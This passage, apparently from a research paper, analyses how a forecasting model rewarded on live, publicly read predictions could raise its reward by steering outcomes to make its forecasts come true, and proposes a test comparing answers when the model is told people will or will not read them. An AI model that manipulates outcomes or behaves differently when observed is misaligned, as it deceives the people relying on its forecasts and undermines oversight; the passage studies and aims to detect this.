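As in that scheme, an honest model with a chance p of being correct has an expected reward of p². When the answer is a fact that nobody can change, the model can raise p only by finding a better answer. If the same reward were used for live forecasts that people read, the model could also raise p by making its answer come true. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.8 would increase its expected reward by 0.15, compared with 0.05 under the Brier score alone.

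A direct test would train one copy of a model on recorded outcomes and another by trial and error on live ones, and tell each copy before every forecast whether people would read it. In the project example, a copy that reports its estimates should answer 0.7 in both cases. A copy that has learned to steer the outcome should answer 0.7 when told that nobody will read the forecast and 0.8 when told that people will.
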